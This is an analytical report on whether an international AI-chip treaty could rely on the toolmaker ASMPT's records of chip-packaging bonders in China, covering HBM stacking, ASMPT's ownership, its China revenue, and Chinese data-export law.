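# ASMPT, China and Hong Kong: can an AI treaty rely on a chip-packaging toolmaker's reports?

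## Why a maker of bonding machines could help to verify an AI treaty

ASMPT makes machines for packaging computer chips, the stage of manufacture at which a factory joins finished pieces of silicon and seals them into a usable part. Some of its machines help to build the processors that run artificial intelligence (AI). The company has its legal seat in the Cayman Islands, lists its shares in Hong Kong and runs its business from Singapore. It earned 42.2% of its revenue from China in the first half of 2026.

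Several groups of researchers have sketched international agreements that would limit AI chips, mostly out of fear that AI systems could escape human control or cause some other catastrophe. No such treaty exists yet. If states signed one, they would need an international organisation, here called the treaty body, to receive and check reports. It would want some evidence that did not come from the government or company under suspicion, and the firms that equip chip factories could supply it. Supplier-based verification means checking treaty compliance through equipment makers' reports on the machines they have sold and still service. ASMPT is a hard test of this idea because it knows useful things about factories in China but has a lot of business to lose there.

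### What a treaty on AI chips has to catch

Training the largest AI models takes thousands of specialised processors. Because these are costly physical objects that few firms can make, most proposals try to control chips and leave software for later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest treaty text. The draft bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, worth about $500,000 in 2025, at a declared and monitored site.

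A government could cheat by hiding chips it already owns. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which could name the owning company for only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. A government could also make new chips in an undeclared factory or on an undeclared production line. Those chips would never enter a register, so the treaty body would have no serial numbers to look for.

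Koopmanschap and Barten think that no one can make frontier AI chips in secret today, because the plants required are too large and complex to hide, and they expect this to hold for the coming years. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise judge that building a covert chip supply chain "appears very difficult". That seems right for a whole hidden industry, but it is less reassuring about a known factory whose owner installs twenty machines and declares ten. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China already has a domestic supply chain that makes some notable AI chips. In such a country, the treaty body would mostly want to know how many machines of the critical kinds are in each building and how heavily they are used.

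Packaging is a good stage at which to count AI processors, because every one must be packaged, whoever designs it and whichever plant prints its circuits. Nearly all leading designs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor, and so need advanced packaging, which joins several chips closely in one package. A few designs, such as Groq's inference chips, do without HBM. Scher and colleagues list a large HBM capacity among the features by which an inspector could recognise an AI chip. The stage also involves few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten count three HBM producers (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) and one dominant firm in the advanced packaging of AI processors, Taiwan's TSMC.

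### How a bonder builds a memory stack

The most important machine here is the thermocompression bonder, or TCB tool, which joins chips with heat and pressure. Before it can start, a memory factory must etch thousands of vertical channels through each memory die (an uncut or unpackaged chip), fill them with copper, grind the silicon very thin, and cover the surface with tiny copper bumps tipped with solder.

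The bonder begins with a base die, which will carry data between the stack and the processor. A suction head picks up a memory die. Cameras compare marks on the die with marks on the surface below, and the machine aligns the two to within about a micrometre, a small fraction of the width of a hair. The head then presses the die down, heats it briefly until the solder melts, and holds it flat while the solder sets. The machine repeats this for every layer, commonly eight or twelve, and plastic fills the gaps between layers. SK Hynix uses a variant in which the bonder only tacks the dies in place and an oven then melts all the solder at once.

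Attaching the processor works in much the same way. The factory sets the processor and its HBM stacks side by side on a thin slab, often silicon, with very fine wiring, and later mounts the whole assembly on a larger base. Many production lines make these joints in an oven too. But large thin chips warp when everything heats up at once, and the closer the bumps sit, the less warping a factory can tolerate. That is why a machine that heats one chip at a time under pressure is appealing.

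Older packaging machines do simpler jobs. A die bonder picks up a chip and fixes it to a base, usually with adhesive. A wire bonder then connects contacts along the chip's edge to the base with metal wires finer than a hair. Most ordinary chips need nothing more. Makers of flash memory even stack dies in a staircase and wire the exposed edges. But an HBM stack exchanges data with its processor over 1,024 lines, or 2,048 in the newest generation, and a chip's edges have no room for the wiring this would take at the necessary speed.

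A new thermocompression bonding (TCB) tool in a factory may therefore matter a lot for an AI treaty, while a new wire bonder matters very little. The TCB tool does not prove that the factory packages AI chips, since chipmakers also use thermocompression for some laptop and server processors.

### What the maker knows about each machine

A toolmaker keeps learning about a machine after shipping it, because its engineers install and repair the machine and the owner orders parts. Everything the maker knows about one machine is that machine's tool record. All of the maker's machines in customers' factories are its installed base.

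| Item in the tool record | What a treaty body could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Serial number | Which machine this is, so that an inspector can match it to one on the factory floor |
| Buyer | Which company has the capacity, and whether that company has declared any such work |
| Site | Where to send an inspector or point a satellite |
| Delivery date | When capacity grew, and whether buying sped up just before the treaty took effect |
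| Upgrades | Whether the owner has refitted the machine for finer joints or taller stacks |
| Spare parts | Roughly how hard the machine works, since some parts wear out with use |
| Service visits | That an engineer saw the machine at a given address on a given day |

Service visits are probably the most valuable entries, because someone from another company sees the machine, whereas the address is what the buyer claimed at the time of sale. The rest of the record becomes outdated if the owner resells the machine, moves it across the country or learns to repair it without help.

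A count of machines also gives a rough ceiling on output. If a bonder placed one die every four seconds for twenty hours a day, figures chosen only for illustration, it would place 18,000 dies a day. At twelve dies to a stack and eight stacks to a processor, that is enough memory for about 187 processors a day, or some 68,000 a year. Real speeds vary, and some stacks fail. The owner would also need memory dies and processors, so one undeclared bonder is not enough for an AI programme. Even so, at this rate it could stack the memory for 16 processors in under two hours. That is about as many processors as the draft treaty would let an owner keep outside a monitored site, or more than it would allow if each one outperforms an H100.

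### What the verification literature proposes

Counting chipmaking machines to verify an AI treaty has been proposed before. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect violations, including visits to chip factories. Inspectors could use a plant's floor area, or its number of lithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon), to set an upper bound on its chip output. Governments could also check customs data for sudden surges in hardware imports. Wasil and colleagues note that a state could hide manufacturing capacity from inspectors and evade the customs check by making chips at home. The only equipment maker they name is ASML, the Dutch firm that alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. They name it because its machines indicate what a factory can make, and they do not suggest that ASML itself should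 report.

Scher and Thiergart go further up the supply chain, proposing a registry of production facilities, documents that follow components from firm to firm, and factory inspections. They think states could have these ready in under a year. They would also have intelligence agencies and an international body track inputs, from raw materials to ASML's machines. They estimate this would take one to three years to prepare, and they leave the details to future work. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) similarly lists watching for new factories, restricting critical equipment and inspecting plants.

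*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives makers of chipmaking machines no role in its main text. It does consider suppliers to data centres, whose documents could help to expose a hidden site because a data centre needs many specialised components besides chips. But it lists this among its supplementary methods, which are too narrow or too easy to get around to be relied on alone. To find undeclared chips, it relies more on whistleblowers, national intelligence and tracking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction.

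Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, monitoring would cover the making of HBM and processor dies, as well as testing, packaging and assembly. The treaty body would have to authorise and track every transfer of equipment for making AI chips. Even a sale between two member states would need the unanimous consent of an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China. The draft is stricter about machines than about chips because a chip is useful for a few years, while a factory can go on producing for many, so a country could join, build up its factories and then withdraw. But member states could freely trade equipment for making other advanced chips. The draft leaves it to a future annex to define which equipment belongs in each category, so a TCB tool could end up either controlled or freely traded.

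Only one proposal comes close to supplier-based verification. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes an international body to coordinate declarations, inspections and reporting by firms that make chip tools. Its register of critical equipment has a tier for advanced packaging that lists hybrid bonders, which join copper directly to copper without solder, and equipment for producing HBM. The HBM category would include TCB tools, although the list does not mention them. Firms would keep tamper-resistant records of transfers, and inspectors would visit suppliers as well as chip factories. A firm that failed to declare a transfer could lose access to controlled parts or face sanctions. The paper cites a precedent in American rules on conflict minerals, which combine company paperwork with outside audits.

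This outline is sensible, but Al Ramiah and colleagues treat the duty to declare as something a regime can simply impose. They do not ask what happens when a toolmaker's customers, staff and files are in a country whose government objects. Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems to study only technical feasibility. They compare eight proposals, two of which include export controls on factory equipment, but none of their categories covers reports from equipment makers. The literature hardly discusses these firms as sources of evidence.

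### Compulsion and belief

A treaty binds states, so a government with power over ASMPT would have to order the company to report. Several governments have some power over it, and they may want opposite things.

If ASMPT does report, the treaty body must still judge whether to believe it. The best guide here is *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a paper on how to check where exported AI chips end up. It gives checks on export paperwork its lowest rating for effectiveness, because a moderately resourced cheat can forge documents or hide behind shell companies. It does not discuss toolmakers, but its main example involves a supplier. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, one of them an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly used dummy servers with serial-number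 stickers to fool inspectors. If the charges are true, the deception came from people on the seller's side. ASMPT earns two-fifths of its revenue in China, so it also has a reason to keep its customers there happy.

Independent records would still be worth having. Avellar and Grunewald point out that an inspector needs a record of which chips should be in a building to confirm that the right ones are there. An inspector checking bonders would need the same kind of record. They also recall that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, missed Iraq's secret weapons programme partly because it relied heavily on visits to known facilities. It later began to draw on much wider information about each state. A toolmaker's records would add information of this kind, and a customer could falsify them only by deceiving the toolmaker or getting its help.

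Whether toolmakers can be made to report, and whether their reports can be believed, depends on whether China has joined the treaty. If it has, the Chinese government could order factories and toolmakers to hand over records, and inspectors could visit a plant and compare its bonders with the maker's list. Getting the reports would then be easier than trusting them, because the government enforcing the duty to report might also have something to hide.

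If China stayed out of the treaty, inspectors could not enter mainland factories, so ASMPT's knowledge would be far more useful, but Beijing would also have strong reason to stop the company from sharing it. The draft by Scher and colleagues presumes that members will refuse to sell chipmaking equipment to states outside the treaty. If ASMPT's home governments followed that rule, the company would deliver no new machines to China, and if they also cut off parts and repairs, its engineers would stop visiting the old ones. The tool records would then describe the installed base as of the day the treaty began, and they would become less accurate every year.

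## ASMPT: where it is owned, run, staffed and paid

A government that wants ASMPT to hand over its tool records, or to keep them from a treaty body, needs leverage over the company through its legal seat, managers, engineers, factories or customers. These are spread across several countries, and ASMPT's accounts show fairly well where.

### Owners and managers

ASMPT Limited, the group's parent company, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands. It owns the operating companies and makes nothing itself. Its shares have traded in Hong Kong since 1989, and Deloitte's Hong Kong firm audits its accounts. Managers run the group from Singapore, apparently a fairly recent arrangement. ASM Pacific Technology's *2019 Annual Report*, published under the company's former name, still carried an address in Tsing Yi, Hong Kong.

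ASMPT's largest shareholder is its former parent, ASM International, a Dutch company (separate from ASML) that makes machines for depositing thin films on silicon wafers. It still held 24.55% of the shares at the end of June 2026, according to ASMPT's *Interim Report 2026* (2026). The American fund manager Capital Group held 10.06%, and Fidelity International, JPMorgan and BlackRock each held between 5% and 9%. Hong Kong requires anyone with 5% or more of a listed company to disclose the holding, and no mainland Chinese investor has disclosed one in ASMPT. Mainland investors may own smaller stakes, but Beijing has no visible large shareholder through which to instruct the board.

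ASM International comes closest to having that kind of voice. Its chief executive, Hichem M'Saad, and its chief financial officer, Paul Verhagen, hold two of ASMPT's seven board seats. But its quarter of the shares falls well short of control, and the Dutch government could at most use that stake to put pressure on ASMPT.

ASMPT's *Annual Report 2025* lists the directors' nationalities at the end of 2025 as Singaporean, Hong Kong, German, Dutch, Australian, American and Tunisian. The general counsel, Jupiter Kong, oversees legal and compliance work for the whole group and qualified as a lawyer in Singapore, so a request for tool records would probably go to someone there first. Robin Ng, chief executive since 2020, left the board in May 2026 but agreed to stay in the job while the company looked for a successor. Bassel Haddad, apparently that successor, joined the board as its only executive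 director on 11 August.

### Staff and subsidiaries

The workforce is distributed quite differently from the shares. Of about 9,000 employees at the end of 2025, some 4,000 worked in mainland China. Germany had 1,000, Singapore 900, Hong Kong 700, Malaysia 700, Portugal 400 and the United Kingdom 300, with the rest in other countries. The mainland therefore had 44% of the staff, more than four times as many people as the headquarters country. Mainland China and Hong Kong together had just over half. (These figures leave out about 1,600 temporary and outsourced workers.)

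ASMPT also has a lot of its equipment and buildings on the mainland. At the end of 2025, it reported HK$4.90 billion in long-term operating assets, including HK$1.75 billion in China, HK$1.73 billion in Europe and HK$0.94 billion in Singapore.

ASMPT lists seven principal subsidiaries in the mainland, not counting one in liquidation, and owns all of them outright. They include factories in Shenzhen and Huizhou, a company that develops and makes machines in Shanghai, and trading companies that sell packaging and circuit-board equipment. When a factory in, say, Suzhou buys a bonder, the seller may well be a mainland company, and the engineers who install and repair it are probably mainland residents. A treaty body would then want information gathered by people under Beijing's authority. It would matter a great deal whether a full copy was also stored in Singapore, but listed companies do not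 normally publish such details.

The Hong Kong subsidiaries have only about 700 staff, but their roles could matter to a treaty. One sells machines in Hong Kong and also does the group's marketing in Korea. Another trades in Taiwan. A third develops and makes equipment, and a fourth handles logistics and purchasing for the rest of the group. TSMC is based in Taiwan, and SK Hynix and Samsung are based in Korea, so some records of machines at the most important AI chip factories outside China could belong to companies in Hong Kong. That would be awkward for a treaty without China, because paperwork about its members' own factories might be in a Chinese city.

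### Revenue from China

ASMPT's sales in the first half of 2026 were HK$8,902.6 million (US$1.14 billion). Customers in China made up HK$3,758.5 million of this, or 42.2%, up from 38.1% a year earlier. Sales in China rose by 58% over the year and sales everywhere else by 33%, so China accounted for about 52% of the group's sales growth.

ASMPT has long depended on mainland China, which was already its largest market in 2010, with 37.6% of sales. The latest increase looks less dramatic when the second half of 2025 is shown between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. The middle column below is the full-year 2025 figure minus the first-half figure.

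| Customer location | First half 2025 (HK$m) | Second half 2025 (HK$m) | First half 2026 (HK$m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2,383 (38.1%) | 3,287 (43.9%) | 3,759 (42.2%) |
| Taiwan | 530 (8.5%) | 667 (8.9%) | 1,096 (12.3%) |
| Europe | 737 (11.8%) | 1,063 (14.2%) | 1,057 (11.9%) |
| Malaysia | 296 (4.7%) | 393 (5.2%) | 868 (9.7%) |
| Americas | 742 (11.9%) | 810 (10.8%) | 838 (9.4%) |
| Korea | 877 (14.0%) | 278 (3.7%) | 314 (3.5%) |
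| Elsewhere | 684 (10.9%) | 989 (13.2%) | 972 (10.9%) |
| Total | 6,249 | 7,487 | 8,903 |

China's share was higher in late 2025 than it is now. It was low in early 2025 partly because Korea was buying so much. Korean sales then fell from HK$877 million to HK$278 million in the next half-year, and had recovered only to HK$314 million by the first half of 2026. ASMPT gives no reason for the Korean figure, but it says makers of high-bandwidth memory time their purchases by the rollout of HBM4, the newest generation. Most likely, Korean memory makers bought a batch of TCB tools and then paused. If so, orders for the machines that matter most to a treaty come in bursts, and China's demand for ordinary machines helps to support the company between them.

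In the first half of 2026, customers ordered 1.43 times as much as ASMPT delivered. ASMPT describes its orders from China for packaging machines as especially strong. It expected third-quarter revenue of US$630 million to US$690 million, compared with US$630 million in the second quarter.

ASMPT divides revenue by where the customer is, not by who owns it. An inspector would care where a machine stands, but Beijing's ability to steer orders away from ASMPT depends more on ownership. Foreign companies have packaging plants in mainland China (Intel in Chengdu, SK Hynix in Chongqing), and sales to them presumably count as Chinese. Chinese companies also have plants abroad, such as Tongfu Microelectronics' in Malaysia. The 42.2% could therefore be too high or too low as a measure of sales to Chinese-owned customers.

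The company used to report Hong Kong separately from mainland China. ASM's *Annual Report 2003* gives HK$415 million for mainland China and HK$175 million for Hong Kong, and ASM Pacific Technology's *Annual Report 2010* also has a line for each. The current accounts have a line for China but none for Hong Kong. Hong Kong is now either included in the China line or part of the remainder called "Others", which was only HK$40 million in the first half of 2026. If it is in the China line, mainland revenue would be a little below HK$3,758.5 million. The difference is probably small because Hong Kong has few chip factories.

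### What Chinese customers buy

ASMPT attributes the rise in China's share mainly to demand for wire bonders and die bonders. Chinese packaging contractors, which assemble chips for other companies, wanted more of these machines because their factories were busy. The expansion of AI data centres also raised demand, since they need many ordinary chips, such as those that manage power. Chinese electric car makers bought machines that place components on circuit boards. A treaty body can learn little from these sales about who can build AI processors.

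ASMPT reports advanced packaging as a separate business, with revenue of US$339.0 million in the first half of 2026, or 30% of the group's total. The category covers more than the machines that join AI processors to their memory. It includes TCB tools and hybrid bonders, but also equipment for optical transceivers (the parts that turn electrical signals into light for data-centre cables) and high-precision machines for circuit boards. Its revenue grew by 17% over the year while the whole group's grew by 42.5%, so its share must have been around 36% a year earlier. Most of the group's growth so far in 2026 has come from ordinary equipment.

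ASMPT does not publish how much of the 30% comes from TCB tools. Equipment for pluggable optical transceivers brought in about US$75 million of it, which leaves at most US$264 million for TCB tools and everything else in the category. TCB tools therefore made up less than a quarter of group revenue, and probably a good deal less.

The accounts offer only indirect evidence about China. In 2025 ASMPT's TCB revenue grew by about 146%, and the share of its revenue from Asia outside China rose from 24% to 34%, which ASMPT attributes largely to TCB demand. It explains its growth in China by citing wire and die bonders, electric cars and boards for AI servers. It describes its TCB customers without naming them: a leading maker of advanced logic chips, that company's packaging contractors, a global chipmaker that wanted tools for advanced processors, and several memory producers. In July 2026 the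 packaging contractors ordered more than 50 TCB tools at once, and ASMPT does not disclose where the tools will be installed.

Nearly all TCB tools probably go to Taiwan, Korea and other places outside China. But the accounts cannot show that none go to China, so they are no substitute for tool records. Even small numbers would matter. If a TCB tool cost US$2 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, a dozen would add US$24 million to revenue. That is about 5% of what ASMPT earned in China in the half-year, and nobody reading the accounts would notice. At the illustrative speed used earlier, a dozen bonders could stack the memory for some 800,000 processors a year.

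The mix of machines also affects what a treaty should ask for. A duty to report only TCB tools would cover a small, perhaps tiny, part of ASMPT's business in China, but retaliation could hit all of it, including the wire bonders, which no treaty body wants reports on.

### What losing China would cost

ASMPT does not publish its profit by country, so any estimate has to assume a margin. The simplest assumption is that sales in China are as profitable as the average sale. In the first half of 2026 the group's gross profit, meaning revenue less the cost of producing what it sold, was 41.1% of revenue. On that basis China contributed:

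HK$3,758.5 million × 41.1% ≈ HK$1.54 billion

The whole group's operating profit, after selling, administration and research costs are also deducted, was HK$1.17 billion. Without its China business, and with those other costs unchanged, ASMPT would have made an operating loss of about HK$370 million.

ASMPT's margin in China may differ from its average. The division that makes packaging machines reported a gross margin of 46.4%, and the circuit-board division 34.2%. Gross profit on Chinese sales would be HK$1.74 billion at the higher margin and HK$1.29 billion at the lower one. Both exceed the operating profit. ASMPT would break even without China only if its margin there were below about 31%. Wire and die bonders probably earn less than TCB tools because they are older products, but a margin that low seems unlikely given what the two divisions earn overall.

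A bigger weakness is that the estimate assumes ASMPT would cut no costs other than production costs. A company that lost two-fifths of its customers would need fewer salespeople. If ASMPT could cut its selling costs by the same fraction, it would save about HK$360 million, and the damage would fall to roughly HK$1.19 billion, still its entire operating profit. The estimate also assumes that every production cost would disappear along with the sales, but ASMPT would still have to pay for rent and idle machinery, and dismissing thousands of people is expensive. These errors work in opposite directions, so HK$1.54 billion for a half-year seems a reasonable working figure.

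The first half of 2026 was also a good one, so the latest figures understate how hard ASMPT would find it to do without China in an ordinary year. For 2025, the same method gives HK$2.14 billion of gross profit from China, more than three times the operating profit of HK$0.63 billion.

Losing China would be a disaster for the company's share price and research spending, but it would probably not bankrupt the company quickly. At the end of June 2026 ASMPT had HK$3.63 billion in cash after subtracting bank debt. That would cover losses of HK$370 million per half-year for almost five years, not counting severance pay and assuming the company could get at whatever cash it keeps in the mainland.

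Beijing would more likely threaten part of the business than all of it. If Chinese customers took a quarter of their orders elsewhere, ASMPT would lose about HK$390 million of gross profit in a half-year, a third of its operating profit. No single customer could do that, because the five largest worldwide together account for only about 19% of revenue. The government would have to signal many buyers to switch, and they would need to find other machines while their factories are busy, so the threat would be disruptive to carry out but still credible.

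Most of the pressure would come through customers rather than the profits of the local subsidiaries. ASMPT's current mainland tax bill for the half-year was HK$45 million. At the 15% to 25% rates it pays there, this implies taxable profits of only HK$180 million to HK$300 million, although research tax deductions make the true profits somewhat higher.

The threat also depends on ASMPT being allowed to sell to China. If a treaty without China applied the sales ban from the draft by Scher and colleagues to wire and die bonders as well as TCB tools, ASMPT would lose most of this revenue whether or not it reported anything, and Beijing would have much less to threaten. If the ban covered only the critical tools, most of the Chinese business would continue and Beijing could still use it to apply pressure.

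### Ties that shrank and ties that grew

Since mid-2025 ASMPT has scaled back part of what it owns and operates in mainland China, while its sales there and the value of one of its shareholdings have risen sharply.

In August 2025 ASMPT began to wind up ASMPT Equipment (Shenzhen), a manufacturing subsidiary, as part of a reorganisation of its Chinese production. It wrote off HK$73.9 million of inventory, mainly because of this closure, and the group's restructuring costs for the year were HK$343 million, largely for severance and shutdown expenses. It kept its other factories in Shenzhen and Huizhou. In June 2026 it gave up its shares in SWAT (Semiconductor Wet Advanced Technology), a jointly owned mainland company, for no cash and booked a loss of HK$152.5 million. It has also written down the value of Beijing Borey, another mainland subsidiary, because the business did worse than expected.

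In Shanghai, by contrast, ASMPT paid about RMB 285 million of new capital into its main trading company for chip equipment during 2025. It also raised the registered capital of the Shanghai company that develops and makes machines by RMB 107 million. That company shares the Chinese name 奧芯明 (Aoxinming) with one of the trading companies, while the older subsidiaries have different names. ASMPT may be moving from volume production in Shenzhen towards developing machines in China for Chinese buyers. If so, the mainland will hold more of the group's engineering knowledge even as the number of factories falls.

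Until November 2025 ASMPT owned 49% of AAMI (Advanced Assembly Materials International), a joint venture in lead frames, the metal frames that carry a chip inside an ordinary package. It sold this stake to a company listed in Shanghai, now called Shenzhen Leading Semiconductor Industry, for cash and new shares, and made a gain of HK$1.11 billion. At the end of June 2026 it held 18.99% of the buyer. ASMPT's 29 million shares had a market value of HK$4.71 billion, twice as much as six months earlier and four times the group's operating profit for the half-year. ASMPT's chief financial officer, Katie Xu, and its advanced-packaging adviser, Lim Choon Khoon, sit on the buyer's board.

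ASMPT calls this an investment, and it matters little to daily business. It added HK$39 million to profit in the half-year and paid a dividend of HK$0.3 million. But it exposes ASMPT to China in a way the company cannot easily change. If ASMPT lost a customer in China, it could look for another in Malaysia, but mainland authorities could hold up a sale of shares listed on a mainland exchange. The share price also depends on mainland investors, who might turn against a company that Beijing had criticised.

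ASMPT reduced its ties to the United States in June 2026 by selling NEXX, an American maker of wafer-processing machines, for about HK$851 million. It made the sale to concentrate on packaging. Its main remaining American subsidiaries only sell equipment.

ASMPT has also considered a much larger sale. In January 2026 it began a review of its surface-mount technology (SMT) business, which makes the machines that place components on circuit boards and has its main research centre in Munich. The options were a sale, a joint venture, a separate stock-market listing or keeping the business. The accounts for the first half of 2026 still treated SMT as a continuing business. It brought in 43% of group revenue in that period, and its orders were at a record. ASMPT does not publish China's share of SMT revenue, so it is unclear whether a sale would make the rest of the group more or less dependent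 on Chinese customers. Keeping SMT would preserve a large base in Germany, where ASMPT has about 1,000 employees and where its current tax bill for the half-year was HK$141 million, three times the one in mainland China.

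## A request for records of machines in China, worked through mainland law

Suppose a treaty body asks ASMPT who bought four TCB tools in a chip-packaging factory in Suzhou, when they arrived, how heavily the factory uses them and whether they are still there. The example is invented, but ASMPT's lawyers would have to settle the same legal questions before anyone answered a real request.

ASMPT holds the answers in three places. The sales contract, which gives the serial numbers, buyer, delivery address and delivery date, is in Singapore because in this example the factory bought the tools from a Singapore company in the group. The service logs, which list every visit, upgrade and spare part, are on a server in Shanghai that belongs to a mainland subsidiary. The third place is the memory of an engineer from that subsidiary, who visited the factory last month and saw three bonders where there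 should have been four, but has not written this down.

Mainland law (the law of the People's Republic of China as applied outside Hong Kong and Macau) treats these three pieces of information differently. It includes blocking laws, which forbid people or firms to obey a foreign government's order or to give it data. Much of what follows rests on lawyers' interpretations, because most of the relevant rules date from 2021 or later, and two of the most important from April 2026.

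### The contract in Singapore

Article 36 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, is the rule closest to the request. It bars domestic organisations and individuals from giving data "stored within the mainland territory" to foreign justice or law enforcement institutions without approval from the Chinese authorities, according to a translation by DigiChina, a Stanford University project (*Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021). The rule therefore applies only when both the provider and the data are in the mainland, and neither the Singapore company nor its contract is there.

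The first two drafts of the Data Security Law did not specify where a provider had to be, according to Zhou, Li and Chen (2021) in *How would the Data Security Law Impact Cross-Border Compliance Investigations and Litigations?*, a commentary by lawyers at the Chinese firm Global Law Office. The lawyers suggest that legislators later narrowed the text because China would struggle to punish people abroad.

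Article 2 of the same law is broader, and provides for legal liability when someone handles data outside the mainland in a way that harms China's national security, the public interest, or the lawful rights of Chinese citizens or organisations. The Suzhou factory could complain that ASMPT had harmed it by revealing what it bought. But Article 2 leaves the penalties to other laws, so ASMPT could probably hand over the contract safely under this statute.

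If the seller were one of ASMPT's mainland trading companies, the contract would also be on the mainland and in the same legal position as the service logs. A treaty could avoid this problem by requiring toolmakers to keep a register of serial numbers and delivery addresses at headquarters from the day of each sale.

### Whether a treaty body is a foreign law enforcement institution

The logs meet both conditions in Article 36. If the Shanghai subsidiary emailed them to the treaty body, the remaining issue would be whether the article covers that recipient.

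Zhou and colleagues read "justice or law enforcement institutions" broadly. In the United States, they would count state and federal courts and any part of the executive branch, such as the Department of Justice or the Securities and Exchange Commission. They also note that earlier drafts covered only data that a foreign agency had requested. The final text dropped this condition, so a company that volunteers data needs approval too.

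Article 36 refers to institutions of foreign countries, so it is less clear whether it covers an international organisation. China's State Council, its cabinet, names international organisations when it wants to cover them, as in Article 14 of its 2026 supply-chain regulations. The natural reading is therefore that Article 36 does not cover a treaty body.

ASMPT's staff could not safely rely on that reading, because Chinese officials would decide whether it was right. The treaty body would also probably share the logs with member governments. In a similar situation, some American courts have held that Article 36 does not apply when a party to a lawsuit requests documents, since the party is not a court. A post on the Transnational Litigation Blog, *Applying China's Personal Information Protection Law to U.S. Discovery Requests*, calls this argument weak, because parties usually want documents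 in order to show them to a court. A Chinese official could apply the same reasoning to logs that a treaty body passed to, say, the US Department of Commerce.

The textual argument fails if the treaty works through national governments, because the request would then most likely come to ASMPT from a Singapore ministry with power to compel an answer, and Article 36 plainly covers such a body. ASMPT would have a better legal position in China if the treaty had it report directly to an international secretariat and limited what the secretariat could pass on, but the reports would then be less useful to governments.

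The penalties for breaking Article 36 start at a warning and a possible fine of RMB 100,000 to RMB 1 million. If the consequences are serious, the fine rises to between RMB 1 million and RMB 5 million (about US$700,000), and the authorities may suspend the business or revoke its licence. Losing a licence would harm ASMPT far more than even the largest fine, which is well under 1% of the gross profit the company probably earns in China in half a year.

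The law also punishes individuals, with fines of up to RMB 500,000 (about US$70,000). Zhou and colleagues think that those at risk include IT managers, data protection officers, heads of compliance and whichever senior manager makes the final decision. Someone in Shanghai would have to send the file, and that person would risk a lot for almost no benefit.

There is little public evidence of how strictly officials apply Article 36. Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021) describes an investigation of a large Chinese technology company that began in July 2021, shortly before the law took effect. The investigation covered, among other things, data the company had given to foreign authorities. Officials ordered the company's apps out of Chinese app stores while the investigation was still open, a much more severe measure than any fine in the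 Data Security Law.

### Sending the logs to the parent company

The subsidiary could try to get around Article 36 by sending its logs to Singapore as ordinary business, so that the parent can answer the treaty body. Zhou and colleagues say the Data Security Law does not prohibit communication within a company for management purposes. They still advise subsidiaries to send only highly summarised information, and they think the legal risk depends on who runs the computer system and who knew what.

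If the Shanghai company knows that the logs will go to a foreign agency and sends them, it is probably breaking the law, even if they go to the parent first. If the parent fetches the logs from a server the Shanghai company runs, officials would naturally assume that the Shanghai company helped or at least knew. If the parent runs the server and takes the logs with no local help, Zhou and colleagues call the risk uncertain. But if engineers type their reports straight into a database in Singapore, the data have never been stored in China, and Article 36 generally does not apply.

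So whether ASMPT could report a visit to a bonder may depend on where its service software saves the entry. A toolmaker that wanted to be able to report would keep its service database outside the mainland from the start, because moving it after the treaty body had asked for records would look like evasion. Zhou and colleagues note, however, that data protection law does not forbid companies to move their servers.

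The rules on important data still apply if the server is moved. Important data is a legal category for information whose leak could damage national security, the economy or the public interest. Article 31 governs the export of important data that a company has "collected or produced" while operating in the mainland. The rule depends on where the data come from, so an entry typed directly into a Singapore database could count as an export. The Chinese text sets fines of up to RMB 10 million in serious cases, a tier that DigiChina's English version omits.

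It is unclear whether a bonder's service log is important data, because Article 21 leaves it to ministries and regions to draw up the catalogues. A record that one machine in Suzhou needed a new heater does not look like a matter of national security. A complete list of the TCB tools in China is more sensitive, because it would show roughly how many AI processors the country can package. Dentons' *Interpretation of the Provisions on the Security of Industrial and Supply Chains* (2026) predicts that integrated circuits will be among the sectors the government singles out for supply-chain protection and mentions AI as another candidate, but officials had not published a list by August 2026. ASMPT might therefore be free to export the logs of four tools but not those of its whole installed base, which a treaty body would much prefer to have.

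### Names in the logs

The logs also contain personal information, such as the names of ASMPT's engineers and of the factory staff who let them in. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law, also from 2021, applies the same rule to this information as Article 36 of the Data Security Law, so ASMPT could give it to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body only with Chinese approval. ASMPT could avoid the rule in Article 41 by replacing names with codes, since names aren't needed to count bonders. Article 36 would still apply, because that law defines data as any record of information.

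American judges have not treated the privacy law as much of an obstacle. In *Cadence Design Systems v. Syntronic* (2022), a judge ruled that it did not stop a company from obeying an order to produce evidence, because the law lets companies process personal information without consent when they have a legal duty to do so. Another judge followed this ruling in *Owen v. Elastos Foundation* (2023). The post on the Transnational Litigation Blog argues that both misread the law, because the exception removes only the need for the individual's consent, and Article 41 separately requires the government's approval, with no exceptions. This reading seems right, but a foreign court can still ignore it and order a company to produce evidence.

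Chinese regulators have punished transfers within a corporate group. In May 2025 the Shanghai branch of the internet regulator penalised the local affiliate of a luxury brand for sending customers' data to the brand's global headquarters. According to DLA Piper's *China's data regulator means business* (2026), the affiliate had used none of the legal procedures for exporting data, had not properly informed customers or obtained their separate consent, and had not encrypted the data. The published notice mentioned no fine, and the newsletter Geopolitechs concluded that the penalty was probably only a warning. The Chinese law firm JunHe reports that in January 2026 the same regulator published two more cases of illegal transfers abroad, one involving a hotel management company.

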